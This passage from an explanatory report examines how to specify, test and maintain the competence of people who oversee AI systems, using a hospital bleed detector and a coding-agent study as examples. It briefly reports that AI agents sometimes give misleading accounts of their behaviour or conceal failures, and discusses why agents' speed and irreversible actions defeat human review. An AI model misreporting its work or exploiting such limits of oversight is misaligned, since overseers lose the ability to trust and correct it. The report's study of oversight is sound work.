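| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce risks and gives other interests their proper weight | A clear understanding of what the role is for | Targets and reporting rules that do not discourage overrides |

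Sterz and colleagues think training can support all four conditions, but for each one it works only if the employer provides whatever else the condition requires. Practice with an override button is useless if the button is broken or the hospital routinely ignores the radiologist's overrides. Sterz and colleagues call such controls "pseudo-options" because they only seem to give the overseer influence.

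Strength in three of the conditions cannot make up for the absence of the fourth. A racist who oversees a university admissions system may have the power, knowledge and self-control to change its rankings, but use them to push down applicants of colour. Conflicting duties can also distort an overseer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who must correct unfair scores in an automated hiring system but also invite only the best candidates for interview. If the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, she cannot do both.

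Accountability can improve oversight or weaken it. A radiologist who knows she will have to explain her decisions may read scans more carefully. But if she has to file a report every time she overrides the AI tool, she may accept outputs she doubts.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately left competence out of the four conditions. They expect that a competent overseer is more likely to know what is going on, stay in control and use her powers well, and they doubt that someone without the necessary competence could be effective. But competence has its effect through the four conditions, so it cannot replace any of them. The AI Act comes closer to this view than a skill list does because it requires authority and support as well as competence and training, although none of these obviously covers the overseer's intentions.

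A skill framework can fairly leave out buttons, shifts and targets, just as a driving test does not check the brakes of every car the driver will use. But a certificate does not prove that oversight will work, so managers have to check these things too. Mitchell and colleagues suggest, for instance, removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and giving oversight to people who do not benefit when the AI's output is approved. The second suggestion is difficult to apply to the radiologist, who both uses and oversees the detector and finishes sooner if she agrees with it.

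Adding the missing conditions to the list as skills would not solve this and could make matters worse. If the hospital lists "stays alert throughout long shifts" as a skill, it can blame the radiologist for a mistake that its own rota caused. By Sterz and colleagues' definitions, a person who lacks causal power, epistemic access or self-control with regard to a risk is not morally responsible for reducing it, even if her job description requires it. It would be fairer to list "recognises signs of fatigue and asks for relief" and make sure someone can relieve her.

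### Skills nobody has described and tasks nobody can do

When overseers keep failing at a task, their employer should check whether anyone does it reliably under the same conditions before concluding that the list lacks a skill. If some radiologists regularly find thin bleeds that their colleagues miss, there is a skill to learn, even if nobody has described it yet. The hospital can study its best radiologists and train the others. If even the best people fail after plenty of practice, the problem is probably the task itself.

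An AI agent's speed can make overseeing it impossible. Agents produce plans, records of their actions and other output faster than people can meaningfully review them, according to Mitchell and colleagues. Suppose an agent writes 2,000 words a minute and its overseer reads 250. After an hour, she has seven hours of reading left, and the agent is still writing. A course that doubled her reading speed would still leave her with three more hours of reading for every hour the agent worked.

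A task can also be impossible because the necessary information is missing. Statistical training would not let the clinical safety officer detect a doubling in missed bleeds from three weeks of alert counts, because chance variation hides the change for months. In the spacecraft experiment, by contrast, a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked up all the information they needed to tell that the diagnosis was wrong. Better training might have helped them draw the right conclusion.

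Sometimes the overseer recognises the problem but has no useful way to intervene. Gaube and colleagues separate an overseer's capability to act, which includes skill, authority and willingness, from whether the intervention is feasible. Gardhouse and colleagues explain why it can be infeasible to intervene in what an AI agent does. An emergency stop that shuts a system down after certain events works only if somebody can specify those events in advance, which is often impossible when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist if the agent has done something irreversible. In their view, the AI Act's design rules for oversight wrongly assume that people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and that stopping or reversing its actions is technically feasible.

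These arguments draw on how agents work and on earlier research into automation. They do not establish how fast an agent can work before a trained person loses track, and the limit will vary with the task and the software. Better tools could make it possible for people to oversee some tasks again, for example by having the agent summarise its work so that the overseer has less to read. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their behaviour or conceal failures. An overseer who reads only the summary will miss anything it leaves out.

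The more promising approach is to change the task until a person can do it. Sterz and colleagues suggest letting the overseer slow the system down or having software select which outputs need review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent pause for approval before consequential actions, or present related changes together so that the overseer can judge them as a group. Approval requests work only if there are few enough of them, because people who have to approve one after another stop paying close attention.

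The new task will need skills of its own. Someone has to decide which actions need approval, and to do that they must know which ones the organisation could not undo. The person who approves them must know the work well enough to tell when a plausible request is a bad idea. An analyst can list both skills and an examiner can test them, but only after the employer has given up on having someone watch everything the agent does.

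## Testing whether an overseer is competent

A test has to count an overseer's needless objections as well as the mistakes they catch. Suppose two radiologists are tested on the bleeding detector and each catches eight of its ten mistakes, but one also overrules it on half of the scans it got right. On the ward, she would waste a lot of time and might send healthy patients for treatment.

### Sensitivity and bias

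*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes testing an overseer's competence with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how well people pick out a signal from noise. In oversight, the signal is an error in the AI system's output.

| | The output is wrong | The output is correct |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer objects | Hit | False alarm |
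| The overseer accepts it | Miss | Correct rejection |

The false alarms in this table are the overseer's, not the detector's. If the detector raises a false alarm by marking a calcium deposit as blood, and the radiologist dismisses the mark, she has scored a hit.

The theory assumes that the overseer forms an impression of how likely each output is to be wrong, and objects when that likelihood seems high enough. Wrong outputs tend to seem more suspect than correct ones, but some correct outputs seem more suspect than some wrong ones. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well she tells wrong outputs from correct ones. The criterion (c), which Langer and colleagues call response bias, measures how much evidence she wants before she objects.

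d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0. According to *Signal Detection Theory* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Gauss developed these ideas to describe errors in physical measurement, and psychologists later applied them to judgments.

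Suppose the radiologist objects to 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. Since z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(10%) about −1.28, her d′ is about 2.12 and her c about 0.22. A d′ of 0 would mean she objects to correct outputs as often as to wrong ones. A positive c means she leans towards accepting outputs.

If the hospital tells her to be more suspicious, she might catch 90% of wrong outputs but object to 20% of correct ones. Her d′ would still be 2.12, while her c would fall to −0.22. She would object more readily without being any better at telling which outputs are wrong. Teaching her to distinguish calcium from blood should raise her d′. If she then caught 90% of wrong outputs and still objected to only 10% of correct ones, her d′ would be 2.56.

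Automation bias can raise an overseer's criterion for objecting or lower her sensitivity to errors. A radiologist who notices something odd on a scan but defers to a detector that flagged nothing has set her criterion too high. If she barely looks at the scan because the detector flagged nothing, she has lost sensitivity, and telling her to object more often will not restore it.

When errors are rare, even a good overseer raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of outputs are wrong. In 1,000 outputs, the first version of the radiologist would object to 8 of the 10 wrong ones and 99 of the 990 correct ones, so only about 7.5% of her objections would be right. The more suspicious version would catch one more error and raise 99 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than 99 times as much harm as a needless objection, which may well be true of a bleed in the skull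 but is unlikely for a clumsy sentence in a letter.

The scoring also requires someone to know which outputs are wrong. That is fairly straightforward for a head scan with a confirmed diagnosis. But a hiring manager who checks interview scores for unfairness first needs a standard of fairness, as Langer and colleagues point out. If two managers have different standards, one could count an objection as a hit while the other counts it as a false alarm.

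Langer and colleagues expect d′ to depend on the task and the system as well as the overseer. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments that used signal detection theory to study how the design of on-screen information affects people's ability to check facts extracted by an AI system. A radiologist's d′ measured on one vendor's screen may not hold on another's.

### How many errors a test needs

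A hit rate from a short test is not very reliable. The radiologist's test sketched earlier requires her to find at least 9 of 10 bleeds that the detector did not flag. A radiologist who normally finds only 70% of such bleeds would pass about 15% of the time. With 95% confidence, a score of 9 out of 10 shows only that she finds at least 61% of them.

To show with the same confidence that she detects at least 90% of errors, she would have to find all 29 errors in a test. Someone who detects exactly 90% would find all 29 with a probability of 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, just under the 5% risk the examiner accepts. With 28 errors, the probability would be 5.2%, above that limit. If the examiner allows one miss, the test needs 46 errors.

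Requiring candidates to find all 29 errors also fails many good overseers. A radiologist who finds 95% of errors would find all 29 only about 23% of the time, and one who finds 99% would still fail about one attempt in four. The examiner can fail fewer good candidates by including more errors and allowing some misses, but this makes the test longer.

Waiting for the errors to arise naturally is usually impractical. At the general hospital described earlier, where 5% of patients have a bleed, about 1 scan in 200 shows a bleed that the detector missed. To see 29 such scans, the radiologist would have to read about 5,800. At 20 scans a shift, that would take her 290 shifts, and the vendor might change the software in that time. Someone else would also have to work out independently which of the 5,800 scans showed a missed bleed.

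### Seeded errors and real ones

Testers can instead seed errors by placing known mistakes among real or simulated outputs. If one scan in ten contained a seeded error, the radiologist would see 29 seeded errors in about 15 shifts. The test must also include many correct outputs, because otherwise a candidate who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

However, seeding errors changes what the examiner measures. An overseer who knows she is being tested, and meets an error in every tenth scan, has good reason to object more readily than she would on an ordinary night, so she will probably catch a larger share of the errors in the test than on the ward. The examiner also can't seed kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

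Errors that people invent may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones the system makes. For example, an examiner could erase the detector's mark from a scan with a large, obvious bleed, which the detector would rarely miss. A better test uses the detector's real mistakes from a trial run on archived scans. Even this test leaves out missed bleeds that nobody ever found, because the archive has no record of them.

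The hospital could make the test more realistic by mixing a few archived scans into the ordinary reading list without identifying them. Someone would have to make sure that no clinician acts on the archived scans and that they don't delay a real patient's report.

### A test of people overseeing a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) used seeded errors to test how well people oversee an AI agent that writes code. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short tasks. In each task, they asked the agent to write a function, inspected the result, and submitted it when satisfied. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

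The six tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a hidden defect in another and had an obvious defect in the third. The obvious defect made a set of automatic checks fail, but the hidden defect did not. Dissanayake and colleagues varied the order between participants and told everyone beforehand that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects that had usable outcomes.

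| Task | Hidden defect | Found and fixed | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Left out anyone already listed for another class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Kept the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
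| Build a queue from waiting-list requests | Kept a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Merge class tags that differ only in capital letters | Treated them as different again when sorting | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Total members' charges and refunds | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

Detection varied ninefold between tasks, but confidence hardly varied. Participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they had missed the defect. Asking overseers how sure they were would therefore have been a poor way to find the bad code.

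Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight that people often confuse. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully a person thinks they checked, which the researchers measured with ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what the person visibly does to check, such as reading the code or running an extra test. Effective oversight is whether the person finds and fixes the defect.

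Most participants showed plenty of behavioural oversight. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory ones, so an auditor who only counted checks would have given most of them good marks. But only 40 tasks included a check aimed at something that the task specifically required, and 35 produced evidence that exposed the defect. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 and fixed it in 26, and they fixed two more defects by other routes. In the billing task, for instance, neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would show that the total was not zero.

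Ratings of thoroughness were slightly more useful. Sixteen participants caught one hidden defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. The ratings did not show which participants were more thorough, so a manager could not use them to choose between two overseers. Eye movements and heart rate were not reliable guides either. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went on fixing it.

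Programming skill seems to have mattered more than familiarity with AI. Self-described beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these figures could easily change in a larger study.

The study also shows how much scores on a seeded test depend on the choice of errors. The defects differed more in difficulty in the study than they had when Dissanayake and colleagues piloted them. If an examiner used only the billing and class-times defects, the group would score about 68% when nine in every ten were billing defects, and 15% with the proportions reversed. The tasks were also short and had no real consequences, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort for that reason. The measure of effective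 oversight covers only defects found and fixed, so it gives no false alarm rate from which to calculate d′.

### Whether training helps

Experiments on training give mixed results, and much depends on what the trainee practises. In the spacecraft experiment of Bahner and colleagues, students who had met missed faults in training were far better at catching the aid's first miss than those who had only received a warning. They also looked up more information while everything seemed normal, making 19.1 requests a minute compared with 14.4. When the aid missed a second fault, the groups differed little, with 18.2% of the trained students and 22.2% of the others failing to catch it. The others had learned about as much from experiencing the first miss as the trained students had from their training. The training would still be worthwhile for a hospital, since it is much better for staff to learn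 this in a simulator than while treating a patient.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, ran a larger experiment with the same kind of simulator and 88 engineering students. The students spent a day learning to diagnose faults by hand and had to pass a test on this before taking part. All received a warning that the aid could be wrong, and half then saw it give a wrong diagnosis early in the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 4.5% of the students who had seen it fail followed it, compared with 20.4% of those who had not. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times beforehand made no significant difference.

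Eleven students followed the wrong advice, although they had proved that they could diagnose faults themselves. Six had not looked up everything they needed. The other five had, but four of them seemed not to have taken in what they saw. A hospital that checks its computer logs to confirm that the radiologist opened every image could not detect that the radiologist had failed to take in what the images showed.

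*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) examines overseers who trust themselves too much. The researchers gave 249 people logic questions with advice from an AI system, and found that people who overestimated their own performance relied on the advice too little. Some participants took a tutorial that showed them which questions they had got wrong and why. Afterwards they judged their own ability much more accurately, but their overall performance and their use of the advice improved only slightly, by amounts that could have been due to chance. People who had initially underestimated themselves did significantly worse after the tutorial. The researchers suggest that once these people learned how good they were, they began to feel superior to the AI system.

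*Looks Fine to Me* recently found the opposite pattern, in which participants became better overseers but no better at judging their own work. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had done. They had fixed 27.8% of the hidden defects in that round, and they fixed 51.4% in the second, a difference that remained significant when Dissanayake and colleagues controlled for task difficulty. They did not check more often, but more of their checks were relevant and they interpreted the results better. Their confidence barely changed, from 4.17 in the first round to 4.09 in the second.

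The study had no group without feedback, so ordinary practice may explain some of the improvement. Participants may also have improved because they became more suspicious. One said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Expecting traps is sensible in an experiment but less useful at work, where most outputs are correct.

It is unclear how long the benefit of seeing a failure lasts. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive. But in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students who had seen an early failure still checked more thoroughly after 20 correct diagnoses. One explanation is that the early failure they saw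 was of the same kind as the later one. In the coding study, participants could spot the obvious defect from failed checks but had no such signal for the hidden one, so they may have learned mainly to react to failed checks.

So training seems most likely to work if overseers practise on the kinds of failure they will have to catch, and find out afterwards what they missed. This may also explain why Sterz and colleagues call the benefits of training in earlier research inconsistent, and why *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review, concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency. People who practise for hours with an aid that is nearly always right mostly learn that it is reliable. None of these experiments followed working professionals for months, so the hospital should retest its radiologists rather than assume that a good result will last.

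### Courses, exams, simulations and work on the ward

Employers can choose from several kinds of evidence that an overseer is competent, and the most informative ones are also the most expensive.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course completion | The radiologist attended and heard the warnings | Whether she can act on them | A few hours of her time |
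| Knowledge exam | She can explain the detector's limits | Whether she notices them on a scan | Questions written for this detector |
| Simulation with seeded errors | Her hit and false alarm rates under set conditions | Kinds of error that the examiner left out | Archived scans with known diagnoses |
| Monitored performance at work | How she does with real patients and a real rota | Errors that nobody discovers | Second readings and follow-up |

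The spacecraft experiments suggest that nobody should rely on the first row alone. The students who had only received a warning had in effect completed a course, and most of them still did not catch the aid's first miss. A knowledge exam is still an easy way to exclude people who don't know what the detector is for, and it can test rare situations that are hard to simulate, such as what to do when the whole system goes down.

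Monitoring people at work is easy to do badly, though it sounds like the best evidence. If a senior radiologist rereads only the scans on which the first radiologist and the detector disagree, she will never see a bleed that both of them missed. She could instead reread a random sample of the scans on which the detector raised no alarm. At the general hospital, about 1 in 180 of these contains a bleed, so 500 rereadings would turn up about three, and the first radiologist may have caught those anyway. Estimating the first radiologist's hit rate this way would take years. Her false alarm rate is easier to estimate because the detector's correct outputs are plentiful.

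A workable compromise would be to screen the radiologist with the exam, test her in a simulation before she starts using the detector, and then include one seeded scan a week in her ordinary work. After seven months she would have read about 29 seeded scans at her normal speed and during normal shifts, and the hospital would have a reasonable idea of how well she performs.

### Specifying performance instead of skills

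If a hospital can measure performance, it might not need a list of skills. Instead of asking for "skill in finding unflagged bleeds", it could require radiologists working at night-shift speed to find at least 90% of the bleeds the detector misses and overrule no more than 10% of its correct outputs. The hospital could then choose overseers by their results, whatever their formal qualifications.

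This approach works even when an overseer's skill depends on tacit knowledge. It also requires the hospital to state how many misses it will accept, which the hospital could avoid doing with a list of skills. And it fits how Gaube and colleagues define oversight, since they judge it by the harm it prevents.

But a performance standard does not solve the problem of unknown failures. "90% of the bleeds that the detector misses" means 90% of the missed bleeds in the test, and choosing those takes much the same knowledge as writing a list of skills. An average can also hide a dangerous weakness. A radiologist could reach 90% while missing every thin bleed next to bone. The hospital could set separate standards for different kinds of error, but if it wanted the same confidence about each of five kinds, the test would need 145 errors instead of 29.

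The trainer also learns little from a failed test about why the person failed. If the radiologist finds only 20 of the 29 bleeds, she may not know what a thin bleed looks like, she may know but trust the detector too much, or the screen may be badly designed. The trainer needs something like a list of skills to work out which it is. Some work, such as spotting unfair interview scores, has no agreed right answers to score a test against. In other work, the errors are too rare and too varied to fill a test.

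The hospital would do better to use measured performance to decide who may oversee the detector, and to keep the list for planning the training, choosing the errors in the test and diagnosing failures. If it has to choose between lengthening the list and improving the test, improving the test usually seems more useful, because most published frameworks already contain far more skills than anyone has measured.

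### Why compliance is hard to test

Regulators face similar choices when checking whether an organisation meets the AI Act's oversight requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes checklists and experiments as approaches at opposite ends of a scale.

A checklist turns Article 14 of the Act into items that an auditor can tick. The auditor might confirm that somebody has told the overseer about automation bias, that she has had adequate training on the system's limits, and that there is a stop button. This is quick and cheap, but an organisation could pass every item with an overseer who catches none of the system's errors. The list could also grow indefinitely, with ever more detailed items on the overseer's skills or shift length.

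In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time, and the tester records whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions they should. An organisation could also compare several designs, such as different ways for the system to explain its output, and keep the one that works best. These tests provide evidence that oversight works, but Langer and colleagues warn that they require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, that a single study may not be enough, and that results from one setting may not apply in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. A hospital with 12 radiologists and four updates a year would need nearly 1,400 seeded errors annually to retest everyone after each update. A later version of the paper, *On the complexities of testing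 for compliance with human oversight requirements*, also raises the question of when to update the compliance tests themselves.

Some requirements are hard to test with either approach. The law aims to protect fundamental rights, including fairness, but there are several definitions of fairness and no system can satisfy all of them at once. Other requirements concern the overseer's state of mind. The Act requires overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but it isn't obvious what an aware person would do differently in a test. The skills to test also vary with the job, from sustained vigilance over autonomous vehicles to moral reasoning about credit scores.

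According to Langer and colleagues, the lack of a testable standard may lead small firms without a compliance department to put off using AI because they are unsure whether they comply. They say it could also let almost any arrangement count as compliant, since a firm can always argue afterwards that its oversight was the best possible. That would be harder to argue if the firm had written down a required hit rate in advance and then missed it.

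Langer and colleagues favour combining checklists with empirical testing, and suggest that an auditor could turn to testing when a checklist gives no clear result. That trigger seems wrong, because the most worrying organisation is one that clearly passes the checklist while its overseers still miss most errors. It would be safer to decide by how much harm a missed error could do. The overseers of a bleeding detector would then need a test with seeded errors even if the paperwork was flawless, while a checklist might be enough for a system whose mistakes are easy to notice and reverse.

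## Keeping skill requirements and skills up to date

A radiologist who passes the hospital's test in January may no longer be competent in December. If the vendor has updated the detector, the list of skills behind the test may describe a tool the hospital no longer runs. Even if the list is still right, she may have lost some of the skills on it because the detector now does the work that kept her in practice. This loss is called deskilling, a term that also covers people who never acquire the skill. The hospital can correct an outdated list by studying the detector again, but this won't restore lost skills, and more practice won't help if it is based on an outdated list.

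### How long a framework takes to revise

NIST took 21 months to write its list of AI security skills. According to NIST's *Change Logs*, it added the AI Security area to the NICE Framework on 5 March 2024 with only a title and a description, and planned to write the statements that year. It published a draft for comment on 2 June 2025 and the final statements on 3 December 2025, in version 2.1.0. Only 38 of the 90 statements in the release were newly drafted, so writing new statements probably didn't take up most of the time.

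Version 2.2.0 followed on 28 April 2026. It added a work role for managing risks in technology supply chains and supplied statements for the cryptography and secure software development areas. It does not seem to have changed the AI area. NIST's release summary mentions an updated description of AI Security, but the sentence is identical to one in the previous summary, and the change log records no such update.

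NIST's *NICE Framework Revisions* allows one major and two minor releases a year, each after public comment, but NIST published only four releases in the 26 months from March 2024 to April 2026. The release schedule therefore does not explain the delay. Some of the slowness is deliberate, because NIST seeks consensus among the framework's users and has to weigh new needs against their wish for stability. A major revision can disrupt the software and other tools that organisations have built on the previous version.

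New statements then take time to reach the people who need them. NIST's *NICE Releases NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* lets employers keep using older versions. Colleges can take even longer to update. Those in the National Security Agency's cybersecurity education programme, which Blair Taylor described in the NIST webinar, must show every five years that their courses match its requirements. An overseer could therefore have trained on material several years older than the list her employer uses.

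AI models change much faster than this. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines language models' scores on more than 50 benchmarks into a single index. It counted 17 models that took first place between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, about a dozen new leaders would have appeared while NIST was writing its AI statements, and about seven would appear in the year the UK consortium has for its first framework. The count somewhat overstates the pace of change, because Epoch counts a model as a new leader even when its lead is within the margin of error.

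It makes more sense to review skill requirements when the installed system or the work around it changes than when a new model tops the leaderboard. A new leading model may not change an overseer's task. The hospital's bleeding detector is separate software, and it works the same way after a company releases a better language model. Even an organisation that does use language models may keep an older one for months. The overseer's task can also change without a new model, for instance if the hospital replaces a scanner or decides to show the detector's marks earlier.

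### Which statements go out of date

Some skill statements last much longer than others. General statements apply to many systems, task-specific ones to a particular kind of work, and system-specific ones to a single product. The table sorts some of the radiologist's requirements into these three types.

| Statement | Type | What would make it out of date | When to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how the share of patients with a bleed affects the meaning of an alarm | General | Very little, although the local share can change | Every few years |
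| Skill in reporting a suspected fault to someone who can act on it | General | A change in who has authority over the detector | When the hospital reorganises |
| Skill in distinguishing calcium from fresh blood | Task-specific | A new kind of scan, or a change in who reads it | When equipment or duties change |
| Knowledge of the kinds of scan on which this detector does badly | System-specific | An update to the detector, or a new scanner | At every update |
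| Knowledge of where the marks appear and how to dismiss them | System-specific | A redesigned screen | At every update |

NIST's corrections suggest that general statements rarely become obsolete. Version 2.2.0 lists eight administrative changes to individual statements, of which four dealt with duplicates, two removed statements that were too broad, and two were rewordings. NIST did not remove any statement because the technology had changed. It may not have been looking for obsolete statements, but a statement like "Knowledge of privacy laws and regulations" can remain accurate for decades while the laws change.

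An employer's list would last longer if it kept only general statements, but those help least when someone has to find a particular error. A radiologist may understand how base rates affect an alarm and still not know that the detector misses thin bleeds next to bone. It would be better to keep the system-specific statements in a separate document that the safety officer revises after every update, so that the hospital could revise the rest of the list less often.

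An invented example shows how quickly a list could become unreliable if nobody updates it. Suppose 20% of the statements that are still current go out of date each year. After two years, 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, are still current. If a task needs five statements and each goes out of date independently of the others, the chance that all five are current is 0.64⁵, or about 11%. If a hospital reviewed the list once a year, the chance would still fall to about 33% just before each review.

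One update can make several statements wrong at once, so real statements will not lapse independently. If all five always lapsed together, the chance that they were all current after two years would be 64%. Statements will also lapse at different rates. If three lasted indefinitely and the two system-specific ones each lapsed independently at 20% a year, the chance that both were still current after two years would be 41%. The hospital could then keep the whole set current by rechecking those two after each update.

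An outdated list of the detector's weaknesses can be worse than no list. For example, the vendor might fix the detector's weakness on blurred scans but make it less reliable on scans taken after surgery. A radiologist who remembers the old list would then check blurred scans with extra care and the rest, including those taken after surgery, less carefully.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains how automation can weaken the skills needed to supervise it, mainly in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

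Operators lose manual and mental skills they don't use. Someone who used to adjust a process smoothly by hand becomes clumsy, and knowledge that people seldom use is harder to recall. Operators also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, which they can no longer do if the machine is in control.

The operator of an automated system usually has to take over because something unusual has gone wrong. This takes more skill than routine work, but the operator has had little recent practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. She also warned that the first generation of operators supervise automation using skills they learned by doing the work manually, which later generations will not have.

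The argument applies less directly to the radiologist, because the hospital has not handed the task over to the detector. She still reads every scan, so she loses practice only if she begins to let the detector do the searching. Some professionals seem to be getting less unaided practice. In the ISC2 survey of cybersecurity staff, 48% said they spent less time on tasks without AI help than a year earlier, and 28% said they spent more. The survey did not measure whether their skills had declined.

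### Evidence from colonoscopy

The best-known evidence of deskilling among doctors comes from a study of colonoscopies in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors performed without the software once they had started using it in other procedures.

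*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a retrospective study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found one in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without the software (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

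Something other than exposure to AI may have changed between the two periods, because the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without it. According to Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the study ran from September 2021 to March 2022, so it broadly compared an autumn with a winter. The patients may also have differed. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news outlet, reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but they could not rule out every other difference. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

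The detection rate is also an indirect measure of skill. Nobody knows how many of the patients had an adenoma, so the rate could fall because doctors missed more adenomas or because fewer patients had one.

A later trial in Norway did not find a lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through periods without detection software, with it, and after its removal.

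| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Colonoscopies analysed | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, with and without AI |
| When they measured unaided work after exposure | While the doctors still used AI in other procedures | After the software had gone |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
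| Experienced doctors, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors, before and after | Not studied | 31.9% and 36.3% |

In Norway, the less experienced doctors' detection rate rose to 39.5% while they used the software. After the software was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. Six doctors had lower rates than at the start, five had higher rates and two had about the same.

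Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible. Doctors who use the software in some procedures may search less actively in the others, and recover when they stop using it altogether. If so, the Polish study measured a temporary change in behaviour rather than a permanent loss of ability. That would still matter in a hospital that uses the software every day, because its doctors would never stop using it long enough to recover.

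The Norwegian trial is weaker evidence against deskilling than its size suggests. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, close to the Polish result. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final period. The less experienced doctors also did their final colonoscopies an average of nearly two years after entering the study, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

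Other research is consistent with the Norwegian trial. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall after AI was introduced. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with detection software later performed better, but the study included only six doctors. On this evidence, a hospital has good reason to monitor its radiologists' unaided skills but should not assume that those skills are declining.

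### Skills that people lose without noticing or never learn

Doctors whose results appear in a registry have some chance of noticing a decline, but in many office jobs nobody measures unaided work. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm whose staff had relied for years on software that automated part of their work. The staff remained responsible for the results but gradually lost the understanding they needed to produce or check them.

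Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing cycle. As people rely on the software more, they become complacent. They pay less attention to what it is doing, put less effort into maintaining their own knowledge and check its output less carefully. Their skills weaken, so they rely on it even more. Managers can become complacent too, because the work still gets done. Both groups can miss the loss of skill while the software works, and at this firm it became obvious when the company stopped using the software.

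This case study of one firm shows how skills can erode but not how often they do. The researchers had no tests of the accountants' skills from before the software arrived, so they had to reconstruct the process from people's accounts. Still, the case shows why a hospital should not rely on radiologists to report that they are out of practice.

People who learn a job with AI from the start may never acquire the skills they need to oversee it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 52 programmers, mostly junior, who had to use an unfamiliar software library. Half of them could ask an AI assistant for help. Those with the assistant did not work significantly faster, and they scored 50% on average in a quiz soon afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill they would most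 need to check AI-written code.

Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better in the quiz than those who had it do the work. However, they chose their own approach, so the better learners may have asked more questions. The experiment also covered only one library and one session, and it cannot show whether the gap would persist after months of work.

### Retraining after an update

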